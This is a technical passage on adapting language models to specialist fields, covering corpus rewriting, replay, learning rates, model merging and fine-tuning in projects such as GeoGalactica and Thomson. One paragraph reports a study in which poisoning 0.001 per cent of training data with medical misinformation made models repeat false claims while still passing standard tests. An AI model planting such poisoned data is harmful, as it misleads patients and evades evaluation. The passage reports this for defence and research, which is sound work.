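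One published example of the rewriting starts from a court opinion about Wisconsin prisoners whom the state had transferred, or planned to transfer, to other prisons. The prisoners had asked for habeas corpus, in which a court reviews whether a detention is lawful. The reasoning in the original is continuous prose, interrupted by a stray page number and long strings of citations. The governing rule appears inside a longer sentence: habeas corpus can't be used against a transfer between prisons unless the move amounts to "a quantum change in the level of custody".

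The rewritten version is a short lesson that sets out the facts and then two questions, whether Wisconsin is the right place to file and whether a prisoner can challenge a detention that hasn't started. In the analysis, the answer to both is yes, but the petitions still fail because the rule excludes ordinary transfers. The lesson ends with a question and answer that define "a quantum change" as a sharp increase in restriction, such as a move towards solitary confinement. The model is therefore trained on the rule both as part of an argument and as the answer to a question, and the question form is closer to how a lawyer would ask about it.

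The rewriting also replaces full citations with the names of the main cases, which makes the lesson easier to read but removes details a lawyer needs to find the judgment. Keeping company documents in the mixture with the rewritings limits this loss.

### Why rewriting helps

Rewriting can help by giving the model practice in answering questions and by presenting each fact more than once. Cheng, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension*, studied mainly the effect of practice. They further trained LLaMA-7B on unaltered documents from biomedicine, finance and law. After fine-tuning on each task, the specialists beat the original model in all three fields, by 2.3, 1.0 and 3.4 points. But when given only a prompt, they did worse than the original in biomedicine and finance. Cheng and colleagues concluded that the models had gained knowledge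 but lost some of their ability to answer questions.

Their remedy, AdaptLLM, adds exercises after each document. A program finds sentences for them by searching for fixed patterns. If "Therefore" joins two sentences, for example, the program writes a question about whether the first implies the second, and it uses a paper's title as the answer to a request for a summary. Each document yields about two exercises. Cheng and colleagues also mixed in general instructions with answers, and tested the components separately. The scores below are averages across tasks in each field for models given only a prompt.

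| Text used for further training | Biomedicine | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaMA-7B) | 44.2 | 58.6 | 34.2 |
| Documents | 41.7 | 57.6 | 35.0 |
| Documents with exercises | 44.3 | 60.0 | 37.0 |
| General instructions | 43.3 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| Documents and general instructions | 44.8 | 61.7 | 34.7 |
| Documents with exercises and general instructions | 47.3 | 63.4 | 38.5 |

Documents with exercises produced better results than plain documents in every field. In finance and law, however, general instructions alone produced most of the final gain, 3.6 of 4.8 points and 3.6 of 4.3 points respectively. In biomedicine, documents with exercises raised the score by only 0.1 points and general instructions alone lowered it by 0.9, but combining them raised it by 3.1. A team that reports only the starting and final scores could therefore credit its corpus with too much of the gain.

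Later projects replaced the fixed patterns with language models. *TransformLLM* (2024) applies this approach to law. Chen, Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT turn 5.25 million medical documents in Chinese and English into Chinese questions and answers for HuatuoGPT-II.

Repetition is most clearly useful when the corpus is small. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) say in *Synthetic continued pretraining* that a model may need to be trained on a fact in hundreds or thousands of different forms before it can use that fact reliably. One reason is that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. Specialist facts rarely appear that often, and many appear in only one document.

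Yang and colleagues tested a remedy called EntiGraph on 265 articles and short books totalling 1.3 million tokens. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, first listed the people, places and ideas in each text. With the text in its prompt, it then wrote about how these were related, two or three at a time. This produced 455 million tokens, 350 times the original amount. The team trained Llama 3 8B on the result and asked it 4,609 questions about the texts, each with four answer choices.

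| Model | Without the texts | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.5% | 60.4% |
| After training on EntiGraph text | 56.2% | 62.6% |

Training on the original texts alone left the model below its starting score. Simple paraphrases helped less than EntiGraph, and their benefit grew more slowly as the team added more. GPT-4 scored 51.3 per cent without the texts, so Llama's higher score can't come entirely from what GPT-4 already knew about them. Retrieval alone worked better than training alone, and using both worked best. However, retrieval had nearly ideal conditions, because the search found the right text for 99.6 per cent of the questions.

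A simple mathematical model suggests why restating old information helps. Suppose a document links A with B in one passage and B with C in another. Training on the document teaches those two links, but the model may never connect A with C. A new text about A and C states the connection directly. Yang and colleagues describe the share of all links that the model knows after t new texts as

$$\text{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\left(1-\sum_k \mu_k(1-a_k)^t\right)$$

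Here p is the share of links that the source states outright, and C is the further share that a reader could work out from it. The sum groups those further links by difficulty, where μ_k is the fraction in group k and a_k is the chance that one new text supplies a given link in that group. New texts supply the easy links quickly and the hard ones slowly, until the total levels off near p + C. A curve of this shape closely fitted the measured accuracy. The formula also implies that faithful rewriting can't teach anything that doesn't follow from the source.

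This evidence doesn't apply directly to a large corpus. Expanding GeoGalactica's papers 350 times would produce more than 18 trillion tokens, while the full training sets of leading open models had reached 15 trillion by 2024. Thomson's mixture has only about one token of rewritten text for each token of company documents. Developers at this scale have to choose which documents to rewrite, and can't assume one or two new versions will produce the gains Yang and colleagues found.

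Alibaba's experiments come closer to ordinary practice. The company rewrote about 20 billion of its 40 billion tokens of industrial text, using ten kinds of document, such as manuals, buying guides and failure reports, and eight writing styles. In one trial, it trained three copies of a 4-billion-weight model on 10 billion tokens of industrial text and 15 billion of general text. Scores on IndustryBench rose by 2.5 points for the copy trained on original documents, 5.1 for the copy trained on rewritings in a single style, and 6.7 for the copy trained on rewritings in many styles. The single-style copy scored about a point lower than the other two on a general knowledge test. Both rewriting and variety seem to matter, although Alibaba had used the same benchmark to guide its choices and reported no margins of error for this trial.

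Choosing what to rewrite based on the model's mistakes added little. Alibaba had a partly trained model answer each question eight times, then created extra training questions where it did badly. On a scale of 0 to 5, later answers averaged 2.217 with these questions, 2.206 with randomly chosen ones and 2.159 with none, so most of the benefit came from simply adding questions and answers.

The best evidence for the corpus as a whole is a paired comparison by Alibaba, which gave its starting model and the further pre-trained one the same fine-tuning, then tested both on turning buyers' requests into structured specifications. The further pre-trained model's share of exactly correct specifications was 2.97 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 2.11 to 3.86). The specialist stage therefore gave a modest benefit, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the rewritings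 from that of the original documents.

### False statements in the corpus

A model that rewrites a document may add things the document doesn't contain. In one of Alibaba's examples, a web page says that light in optical fibre travels "N times faster than electricity". The rewritten article corrects this and gives the actual speed, about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The correction is right, but the figure came from the model's own knowledge. Where that knowledge is wrong, rewriting adds errors stated as fact to the training text. The court lesson may also contain an addition, since its remark about solitary confinement doesn't appear in the published extract of the opinion.

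Giving the rewriting model the source text reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. When Yang and colleagues asked their trained models for longer summaries from memory, the one trained on EntiGraph text added only a few false claims, while the one trained on the originals added many. HuatuoGPT-II's developers used automatic checks to keep each answer close to its source. For Thomson, Chen and colleagues had people assess the candidate rewriting models before choosing one, but this isn't the same as checking individual documents. They acknowledge that synthetic text contains invented statements and plan to reduce them in the next version.

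Errors in the original documents need different treatment. Alibaba had a language model search them for doubtful statements and look for evidence online when its confidence was lower. The model could change a passage only if it found support for the correction. For example, one passage attributed stainless steel's rust resistance to a change in the steel's electrical potential. The edited version attributes it to a thin, chromium-rich film that forms on the surface.

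To measure the effect, Alibaba trained one small model on the original documents and another on the corrected ones, then had both choose between the old and new versions of 5,000 statements. The first chose the new version 52.2 per cent of the time, about the rate of guessing, and the second 66.1 per cent. The edits made up only about 2 per cent of the text, so small changes to the text can influence which version a model chooses. It is less certain that the edits made the model more accurate, because no independent expert checked the corrections and Alibaba did not randomise the order of the two options.

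Retracted papers often remain online and read like any other article, so a quality filter will usually keep them. A team can check for them more simply by storing each paper's identifier and comparing its collection with lists of retractions before training and again before each new version. Lin and colleagues had gathered these identifiers, but their main account of the corpus does not mention checking them against such lists.

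Deliberate falsehoods are harder to find. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a public dataset widely used for training. Replacing 0.001 per cent of the training tokens with medical misinformation made the models more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they still did as well as clean models on standard medical tests.

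In GeoGalactica's geoscience text, 0.001 per cent would be about 527,000 tokens, or 55 papers of average length. This comparison only gives a sense of scale and isn't a threshold. According to a summary of the study by NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, the attacks targeted selected medical topics. The same number of ordinary mistakes, spread over thousands of subjects, might have much less effect. A specialist corpus may be more vulnerable in another way, because it may contain only a few documents that could contradict a false one on a narrow question.

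### Rights to the text

Permission to read a paper doesn't always include permission to train a model on it. For GeoGalactica, Lin and colleagues obtained copies of open-access papers from Sci-Hub, a website that distributes research articles without regard to publishers' rights. They say they also obtained rights from publishers they work with and respected copyright, and they invite anyone with a complaint to contact them. They have kept the collected papers private, so an organisation that wants to build on GeoGalactica can't check the licence of each paper it was trained on.

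Thomson Reuters is in a stronger position because much of its text comes from its own archives, and the company reports that it checked the licences of all its training data. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control over the text used to train Qwen, their starting model. Careful licensing of a specialist corpus settles the rights to the added text but does not resolve any dispute over the original training data.

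## Running the further pre-training without losing general ability

Once the corpus is ready, a team has to decide how much to let the new text change the model. If the model changes too little, it learns hardly anything about the field, and if it changes too much, it loses abilities it already had. The team controls this mainly through the learning rate, the share of replay in the training text and, after training, model merging.

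### Why new text damages old abilities

A language model uses the same weights to continue a French sentence and a court opinion, and each training step adjusts them to fit only the current batch. If the batch contains only court opinions, the loss doesn't penalize getting worse at French. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls this a collision, because the new updates overwrite patterns that older knowledge still depends on.

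The damage starts slowly. By the end of pre-training, a model's weights lie near a low point of its loss on general text, where the slope is almost flat, so a small move in any direction costs little. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, give an approximation that holds near that point:

$$\text{rise in general loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} F\,\Delta$$

Here Δ is the list of changes to the weights, and F measures how sensitive the model's predictions on general text are to those weights. Doubling every change quadruples the damage, and a change of a given size does more damage in weights that strongly affect those predictions.

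To measure the damage, Thede and colleagues trained Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, a raw model with 12 billion weights, on legal text without any replay. They trained it on 12.4 billion tokens, which took more than two passes over a corpus of about 5 billion. The model's accuracy on general tests fell by an average of 12.2 points. Training on German text instead lowered it by 9.6 points. Model size also affected the loss. After German training, a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion weights lost 10.8 points and one with 4 billion lost 19.7.

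A starting model that already follows instructions can lose more abilities during further pre-training. After its original pre-training, its makers taught it to answer questions, reason at length and use tools, with prompts and rewards that look nothing like ordinary documents. Further pre-training rewards it for continuing text instead, and replaying general web text barely exercises the later skills. Chen and colleagues report that, for Thomson, further pre-training did disproportionate damage to the abilities gained in post-training and also weakened the model's handling of long inputs. Such damage can be easy to see, as in the German version of Mistral-7B that mixed languages in nearly every answer. The alternative is to start from a raw model and repeat all the later training, which few organisations could afford.

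### Setting the learning rate

The learning rate scales each update to the weights. In the simplest form of training,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, g_t$$

where θ is the weights at step t, g is the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises, and how steeply) and η is the learning rate. At a high rate the model learns quickly, but the updates can overshoot until the loss shoots up. At a low rate it gets through the corpus having learned little from it.

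GeoGalactica's team used Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight using running averages of past gradients. Those averages are empty when further pre-training begins, so developers usually raise the learning rate gradually over a warm-up period.

Lin and colleagues first aimed for a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ (0.0001), the maximum Meta had used for Galactica-30B, and learned only after several attempts that it was too high. In the first attempt, the gradient size became unstable after about 500 steps. The team blamed 16-bit arithmetic, which can overflow, and switched to slower 32-bit arithmetic. The next attempts also had problems, partly because some machines in the cluster were returning wrong results without reporting an error. After finding the faulty hardware, the team again raised the rate slowly towards 10⁻⁴. The gradient was smallest when the rate was near 10⁻⁵, and a later spike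 ended the run. The team then restarted from the copy saved at step 100 and held the rate at 10⁻⁵. The loss dropped from about 1.60 to 1.40 in the first 300 steps and then slowly to 1.32.

The last two runs used the same batch size and differed mainly in learning rate, so they are good evidence that 10⁻⁴ was too high for this model. They don't show that 10⁻⁵ was the best choice, because a small gradient is a sign of stable training, not necessarily of fast learning. A rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ might have done better. The team's machines also crashed frequently, so it saved a copy of the model every 100 steps. Each step took about three minutes, so a crash lost at most about five hours' work.

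Chen and colleagues chose Thomson's learning rate by running short pilots that differed only in that rate, between about 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁴, and taking the rate with the lowest stable loss. The highest rates made training unstable, and the lowest reduced the loss too slowly. The rate with the lowest training loss also gave the best model after merging, so the team could rely on the pilots without merging and testing every candidate.

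After warm-up, Thomson's learning rate fell in proportion to 1/√t, so at step 40,000 it was half its value at step 10,000. Over the last 20 per cent of training it fell in a straight line to its minimum, to help the weights settle. Many developers use a cosine-shaped decline instead, but its curve depends on the total number of steps, so they have to fix that number in advance. With the inverse square root, a team can add more text halfway through and postpone the final decline.

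Each step of Thomson's training used 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens, so 200 billion tokens take some 47,700 steps, the last 9,500 of them in the final decline. The stage ran on 128 Nvidia B200 processors for just under 12 days, using about 36,000 of the 88,000 processor-hours in the final training run. Chen and colleagues estimate that it took 2.5 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, assuming that the processors ran at 85 per cent of their theoretical peak. The usual rule of six operations per active weight per token gives only about 2 × 10²², because Qwen3.5-397B uses 17 billion of its weights for each token. Since these estimates differ more than tenfold, the processor-hours are a safer basis for a budget.

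A learning rate that works in one project may fail in another. GeoGalactica's final rate was a tenth of its starting model's maximum, and Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CMR Scaling Law*, also cut the rate to a tenth for further pre-training. Yet Thede and colleagues trained at up to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, above the rate that was too high for GeoGalactica. Short pilot runs are a better guide for choosing a rate than any of these figures.

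### Choosing the share of replay

Replay puts general text back into the training loss, so an update that harms general ability raises that loss. But when the total number of training tokens is fixed, each general token replaces a specialist one. Thede and colleagues measured this trade-off by training Nemotron on legal text with different shares of replay, using 12.4 billion tokens in each run. Before this training, the model's loss on legal text was 1.492.

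| Share of replay | Loss on legal text | Rise in general loss | Fall in general test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 |
| 10% | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 |
| 20% | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 0.992 | 0.024 | 3.6 |

A 10 per cent share removed more than three-quarters of the rise in general loss, and the model learned the legal text just as well. A 50 per cent share gave more protection but reduced the legal gain, and general accuracy still fell.

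Few teams can afford such a comparison at full size. They can instead run it on small models, fit a curve to the results and extrapolate. Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, propose this formula for the loss:

$$L(N,D,r)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,r^{\eta}}{D^{\beta}}+\frac{C}{(r+\epsilon)^{\gamma}}$$

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The formula applies separately to specialist and general text, with different constants for each, and r is that kind of text's share of the training mixture. E is the loss that remains no matter how large the model is or how long it trains. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as training gets longer. The last term shrinks as r rises, and the small constant ε keeps it finite when r is zero. Que and colleagues chose this form so that extra training lowers the loss more when r is large.

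Que and colleagues fitted the constants to Qwen1.5 models of 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion weights, using nine mixtures in each of six fields, including law and medicine. The curves explained more than 97 per cent of the variation in loss and accurately predicted the general loss of a 7-billion-weight model not used in the fitting. They report that their longest runs used 26 billion tokens, but the number of steps and the batch size they give multiply to only 2.6 billion. With either figure, applying the curves to a run of 200 billion tokens is a large extrapolation.

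The formula predicts the two losses but leaves open how much general ability a team should give up. Gu and colleagues deal with this by setting a limit. Their critical mixture ratio is the largest share of specialist text that meets two conditions at the end of training:

$$L_{\text{general}}^{\text{after}} \le L_{\text{general}}^{\text{before}} + \tau \qquad\text{and}\qquad L_{\text{specialist}}^{\text{after}} < L_{\text{specialist}}^{\text{before}}$$

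Here τ is the largest rise in general loss the team will tolerate. General loss often rises early in training and then recovers, so Gu and colleagues also check that it has begun to level off or fall.

An invented example shows how the two methods fit together. Suppose that a team has fitted Que and colleagues' formula for one model size and one length of training. The size term then becomes part of the constant, and with r as the share of replay the curves might be:

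$$L_{\text{general}} = 2.40 + 0.02\,r + \frac{0.05}{\sqrt{r+0.01}}$$

$$L_{\text{specialist}} = 1.80 + 0.02\,(1-r) + \frac{0.10}{\sqrt{1.01-r}}$$

| Share of replay | Predicted general loss | Predicted specialist loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.513 | 1.927 |
| 40% | 2.486 | 1.940 |
| 60% | 2.476 | 1.964 |
| 80% | 2.472 | 2.022 |

If the starting model's losses were 2.470 on general text and 2.200 on specialist text, every mixture would improve the specialist loss. A team that tolerates a rise of 0.006 in general loss needs about 60 per cent replay, so the critical mixture ratio is about 40 per cent specialist text. If it tolerates 0.016, the ratio goes up to 60 per cent. The ratio depends heavily on a limit that the team has to choose itself, and the team can't tell from the loss alone how a rise of 0.01 would affect users.

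In experiments on financial text, Gu and colleagues estimated critical ratios of 29.8 per cent for a model with 460 million weights and 34.9 per cent for one with 940 million. Larger models seem able to train on a higher share of specialist text before their loss on general text worsens. For academic papers, which were more common in the original training data, the smaller model's ratio was 36.7 per cent.

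Gu and colleagues had trained these raw models themselves, so they had the original training text available for replay. A team that starts from an open-weight model usually doesn't have that text. About two-thirds of Thomson's mixture came from company documents or rewritings of them, well above these ratios, but its makers could rely on merging to restore some of the lost general ability.

Replay may also help the model learn the specialist text. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained models with 150 million weights on 4 billion tokens, including only 4 million from the target field. When they replayed pre-training data during mid-training, the models learned as much as they would have from up to 2.06 times as many target tokens without replay, compared with 1.87 times for fine-tuning. Replay helped most when the original pre-training had included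 little of the target material. In models with 8 billion weights, it improved success at navigating websites by 4.5 per cent and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2 per cent.

This seems to contradict Que and colleagues, who assume in their formula that specialist loss always falls as the specialist share grows. The difference may arise because Que and colleagues had plenty of specialist text for every run, whereas Kotha and Liang had very little. A team with a few million tokens on a rare subject therefore has more reason to expect replay to help than one with GeoGalactica's 52.7 billion.

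### Adjusting replay during training

A fixed share uses the same amount of replay at the start, when the model has forgotten nothing, as at the end. It also protects every kind of general text equally, although some kinds suffer much more than others. Thede and colleagues' method, Replay on Demand, adjusts the amount and the kind of replay as training proceeds. At each step it gives every candidate passage x a score:

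$$\text{score}(x) = \text{current loss on } x - \text{reference loss on } x$$

For a general passage, the reference is the starting model, so the score measures how much the current model has forgotten. For a specialist passage, the reference is a copy trained only on the specialist corpus until it stopped improving, so the score measures how much remains to be learned. The program draws 2,048 passages, about half of each kind, and trains on the 1,024 with the highest scores. Suppose the loss on a general passage has risen from 2.0 to 2.3, while the loss on a legal passage is 1.9 and the legal reference model's loss on it is 1.7. The general passage scores 0.3 and takes priority over the legal one, which scores 0.2.

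General passages all score zero at first, so training starts almost entirely on specialist text. By the end of the runs, replayed general text had grown to 19–32 per cent of each batch. When Nemotron was trained on German, the method selected the kinds of web text most vulnerable to forgetting at up to 2.1 times their normal frequency, and used less of the mathematics textbooks, which the model had retained well.

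On legal text, Nemotron used 21 per cent replay on average and finished with a legal loss of 0.967. Its general loss rose by 0.071 and its general accuracy fell by 4.9 points. All three results are slightly better than those with a fixed 20 per cent replay, but Thede and colleagues ran each condition only once and warn against reading much into small differences.

The results for Qwen3.5 are less favourable. Its original training text isn't public, so Thede and colleagues replayed Nvidia's text instead. After German training, the 9-billion-weight model lost 6.1 points of general accuracy with Replay on Demand, 5.2 with a fixed 17 per cent share and 3.9 with a fixed 32 per cent share. Replay on Demand fell furthest behind fixed replay in reasoning and mathematics. The larger fixed share made the gain in German only slightly smaller. Loss on substitute text is an imperfect measure of forgetting,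 because a model can learn to predict that text better while its abilities decline in areas the text doesn't cover.

Replay on Demand also requires a reference model and an extra scoring pass over twice as many passages as the model trains on. Thede and colleagues reduced this extra work by having a 4-billion-weight model choose the passages, then training a larger model on the same sequence. A 35-billion-weight Qwen model trained this way fell 5.0 points, compared with 4.4 for a fixed 32 per cent share. The main benefit of Replay on Demand is that a team needn't search for a good share in advance. Where a few small runs can find one, a fixed share is simpler and did about as well in these tests. Four of the study's six authors also worked on Thomson, so it isn't independent support for that project's methods.

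### Merging the models before and after training

Model merging averages each weight's values from before and after further pre-training:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = (1-a)\,W_{\text{before}} + a\,W_{\text{after}}$$

If training moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.58, a merge with a = 0.25 puts it at 0.52. Merging needs no training and takes little time. Thede and colleagues applied merging to the Nemotron model trained on legal text without replay.

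| a | Loss on legal text | Share of legal gain kept | Rise in general loss | Fall in general test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.225 | 51% | 0.038 | 0.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.100 | 75% | 0.135 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.013 | 92% | 0.256 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.970 | 100% | 0.390 | 6.4 |
| 1.0 (no merging) | 0.972 | 100% | 0.553 | 12.2 |

Moving a fifth of the way towards the specialist (a = 0.2) captured half of the legal gain with almost no damage to general ability. The starting model had a lot of room to improve on legal text, so the first part of the change helped greatly, while its general loss was near a low point and at first rose only slowly. The rise in general loss was 3.6 times as large at a = 0.4 as at a = 0.2, close to the factor of four that the approximation for small changes predicts. Beyond a = 0.4, general loss rose less steeply than the approximation predicts.

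At the same legal loss of 0.970, replay preserved general ability better than merging, though the gap was much smaller in test accuracy than in general loss. Merging raised general loss by 0.390, while a 20 per cent share of replay raised it by 0.082. Test accuracy fell by 6.4 points with merging and 5.5 with replay. Merging at a = 0.4 lowered accuracy by only half a point, less than any replay share in the comparison, but lost a quarter of the legal gain. A team can also use both methods, as Thomson's makers did.

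Before adopting merging, Chen and colleagues tried to prevent the damage with lower learning rates, shorter runs and low-rank adaptation, which limits the changes in each block of weights to a few directions. All three reduced forgetting, but they reduced specialist learning by a similar amount. After post-training, none of the resulting models scored higher on specialist or general tests than a version that had skipped the further pre-training.

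Chen and colleagues then ran the sweep of training strengths and merge proportions described earlier, with these settings:

| Setting | Values tested |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 5 × 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Further pre-training | 20, 40, 100 and 200 billion tokens |
| Merge ratio, after to before | From 1:9 to 10:0 (a from 0.1 to 1.0) |

The strength of a run here means its learning rate multiplied by its number of tokens. By this measure, the strongest run was 100 times as strong as the weakest. Models that were trained strongly and then merged cautiously, keeping only a small part of the change from training, beat the gently trained models on both specialist and general tests.

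The figures for Nemotron suggest a possible reason: a strong run produces a large specialist gain, and a cautious merge can keep much of it while removing most of the damage, whereas a gentle run leaves less to keep. But the measure of strength treats doubling the learning rate as equivalent to doubling the text, even though only the extra text can contain new facts, so it can't show whether a team with a small corpus would get the same benefit by raising the rate.

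The sweep's result comes from one laboratory's runs, with its own corpus and post-training. So does the finding that merging made a separate stage of training on long documents unnecessary. Chen and colleagues tried such a stage to restore Thomson's handling of long inputs, but dropped it because merging and the later post-training had largely solved the problem.

The more general claim that merging can restore lost abilities has wider support. Besides the German medical models, which their makers merged for this purpose, the evidence includes a study of finance. *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs* (Ueda, Portet and colleagues, 2026) gave models further pre-training in finance, mathematics or Japanese and tested merges on 18 financial tasks. Merging a specialist with its starting model recovered general knowledge that the training had damaged. Merging specialists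 with each other also improved performance, and some combinations could do tasks that needed skills from more than one field.

Ueda and colleagues compared three ways of merging. Task Arithmetic scales the change that each specialist's training made to the weights and adds it to the starting model. With only one specialist, this is the same as the formula above. It performed strongly, but the results depended heavily on the scaling. TIES discards small changes and resolves conflicts between specialists that push a weight in opposite directions. It was less sensitive to its settings. DARE-TIES is a variant of TIES that first drops some of the changes at random.

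A team can also keep both models and switch between them while generating text, but it then has to run two models. *CPR for LLMs* (Ki, Nam and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on fine-tuned specialists. Merging leaves users with only one model to run, but finding the right proportion takes compute. The averaging itself took Chen and colleagues almost none, but they judged each merge after post-training, so every proportion they tested needed another round of training.

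## Fine-tuning the model to answer questions

A model that has only had further pre-training can continue a geology paper but may still answer a geologist's question badly. Deng and colleagues saw this with K2 when they asked ten geoscience researchers to score answers to 50 open questions from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). With further pre-training alone, the model averaged 1.89 for correctness, below the 2.04 of its starting model, LLaMA-7B. After fine-tuning, it averaged 2.13. These are small differences on a coarse scale, but they suggest that the added knowledge was of little use until the model had learned to answer questions.

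A starting model that already follows instructions, like Thomson's, still needs fine-tuning because further pre-training weakens its ability to answer questions, and merging may not restore all of that ability.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pre-training but usually counts only the answer:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(x,y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

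Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and |y| is its length in tokens. The model takes the prompt as input, but the training loss is computed only on the answer.

### Turning databases and papers into questions

Few fields have a ready-made set of expert questions with answers. For GeoGalactica, Lin and colleagues built one, GeoSignal version 2, from three kinds of material.

Paper metadata supplied the most examples. Besides the abstracts and titles already used for K2, the team paired abstracts with subject categories and each figure's caption with the sentence that discusses the figure. A program finds that sentence by searching for "Fig" and the right number. It has to distinguish Figure 1 from Figure 11, and it picks up an extra sentence when the mention comes at the end of a sentence. The team threw out garbled or very short matches.

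The second source was a group of eight public databases covering minerals, fossids, dinosaurs, earthquakes and other hazards. A template can turn the properties and values they store into questions and answers. For K2, Deng and colleagues give the example of a page about a sample of the mineral abelsonite, where each property's name becomes a question and its value the answer. This takes little work, and the answers are as reliable as the database. But the answers are isolated facts, many of them obscure, and training a model to state facts it doesn't know can encourage false answers elsewhere.

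Finally, the team used ChatGPT to generate 1,000 questions with answers for each geoscience subject, and asked geoscientists to annotate them. For K2, the team had used GPT-4 to write 18,000 questions and answers across 18 subfields, and geoscientists verified most of them.

The counts in the GeoGalactica paper add up to nearly 100 million possible examples. About 40 million of these link one paper to a related one, while only about 324,000 come from the eight databases. A random sample would therefore contain almost no mineral or earthquake facts. K2's makers had faced the same problem and chose their examples by task. True-or-false statements made up less than 1 per cent of their 22.6 million records but 20 per cent of the 39,749 examples they kept.

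The GeoGalactica paper's abstract gives the size of the final set as 1 million pairs, but its main text describes 100,000 samples that the team selected after manual checking and cleaning. Lin and colleagues don't explain the difference. The smaller number is probably closer to what the model trained on, since it describes the final selection. The team limited each training example to 512 tokens. An average geoscience paper is more than 18 times that long, so any example that asked for a summary of a full paper could include only a fragment of it.

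### General instructions first, specialist ones second

Deng and colleagues fine-tuned K2 in two steps, first on Alpaca-GPT4, a set of 52,002 general instructions with answers written by GPT-4, and then on GeoSignal. They compared this order with four alternatives, all starting from the same further pre-trained model. The scores are percentages of multiple-choice questions answered correctly.

| Fine-tuning data | Postgraduate entrance exam (183 questions) | Advanced Placement exams (1,395 questions) |
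|---|---|---|
| Dolly, general tasks written by people | 27.0 | 26.3 |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 34.4 | 26.5 |
| GeoSignal | 37.2 | 27.4 |
| Alpaca-GPT4 and GeoSignal mixed | 33.8 | 23.4 |
| Alpaca-GPT4, then GeoSignal (K2) | 39.9 | 29.8 |

Deng and colleagues compare the result to how people learn to communicate before they can discuss a specialist field. The advantage over mixing is convincing on the Advanced Placement questions, where it is more than three times its standard error, even using the slightly lower K2 score of 29.3 given elsewhere in the paper. On the entrance exam, the advantage is about 11 questions and could be chance. K2's lead over GeoSignal alone could also be chance on both exams. Deng and colleagues didn't test the reverse order, so the benefit may come simply from ending with the material closest to the test.

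The GeoGalactica paper follows the same two steps but does not repeat the comparison. It instead compares GeoGalactica with Galpaca, a version of Galactica-30B that another group fine-tuned only on general Alpaca instructions. Galpaca scored 42.6 on the entrance exam, against 46.6 for GeoGalactica, a difference of about seven questions. On the Advanced Placement exams, Galpaca scored 44.1 against 36.9, a lead of about 100 questions. For basic geoscience, then, a short course of general instructions helped more than the full specialist training. But across 20 subjects, mostly science and mathematics, Galpaca did worse than the original Galactica, averaging 38.9 against 40.6.

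### Low-rank adaptation

K2's makers could afford only a small machine for this stage, so they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a weight matrix W₀. LoRA leaves W₀ alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to the layer's output:

$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is small. K2's makers set r to 8. Each matrix they adapted in LLaMA-7B is 4,096 × 4,096 and has 16.8 million weights, while B and A together have 65,536. They adapted three such matrices in each of the model's 32 layers, so they trained about 6.3 million weights, less than 0.1% of the model. Fine-tuning took 23 hours on a single consumer graphics card, whereas further pre-training, which changed all the weights, had taken 214 hours on four data-centre processors.

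LoRA limits how much fine-tuning changes the model, but this also limits what the model can learn. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Full fine-tuning lowered the model's instruction-following score by 14.87 points, while LoRA lowered it by 4.80. On a test of the new knowledge, however, the LoRA version scored 35.6 and the fully fine-tuned version scored 40.9. K2's developers could accept less learning during fine-tuning because they relied on further pre-training to supply most of the knowledge.

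### Does supervised fine-tuning damage general ability?

Chen and colleagues dropped supervised fine-tuning as a separate stage in training Thomson because, they report, it quickly weakened general abilities, even with a broad mixture of examples that included general replay. They instead used preference training, which they found much less damaging, followed by reinforcement learning.

Other recent work has also found that fine-tuning lowers general scores. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average drop of 33.2 points. Ki and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 8,000 school mathematics problems. Its average score in mathematics rose from 38.3 to 54.9, but its average on three general tests fell from 63.4 to 48.9. This was the largest drop among their four combinations of model and field, and the smallest was 3.4 points.

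Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, argue that much of this damage comes from setting the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, too high. The paper appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. They fine-tuned small models on two tasks that such models do badly. One was calculating a clinical value, such as a stroke-risk score, from a short patient note, and the other was judging how well a product matches a shopper's search. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the models usually learned the task about as well as at higher rates and kept much more of their general ability. Many earlier studies that reported severe damage had used 5 × 10⁻⁶ or 2 × 10⁻⁵.

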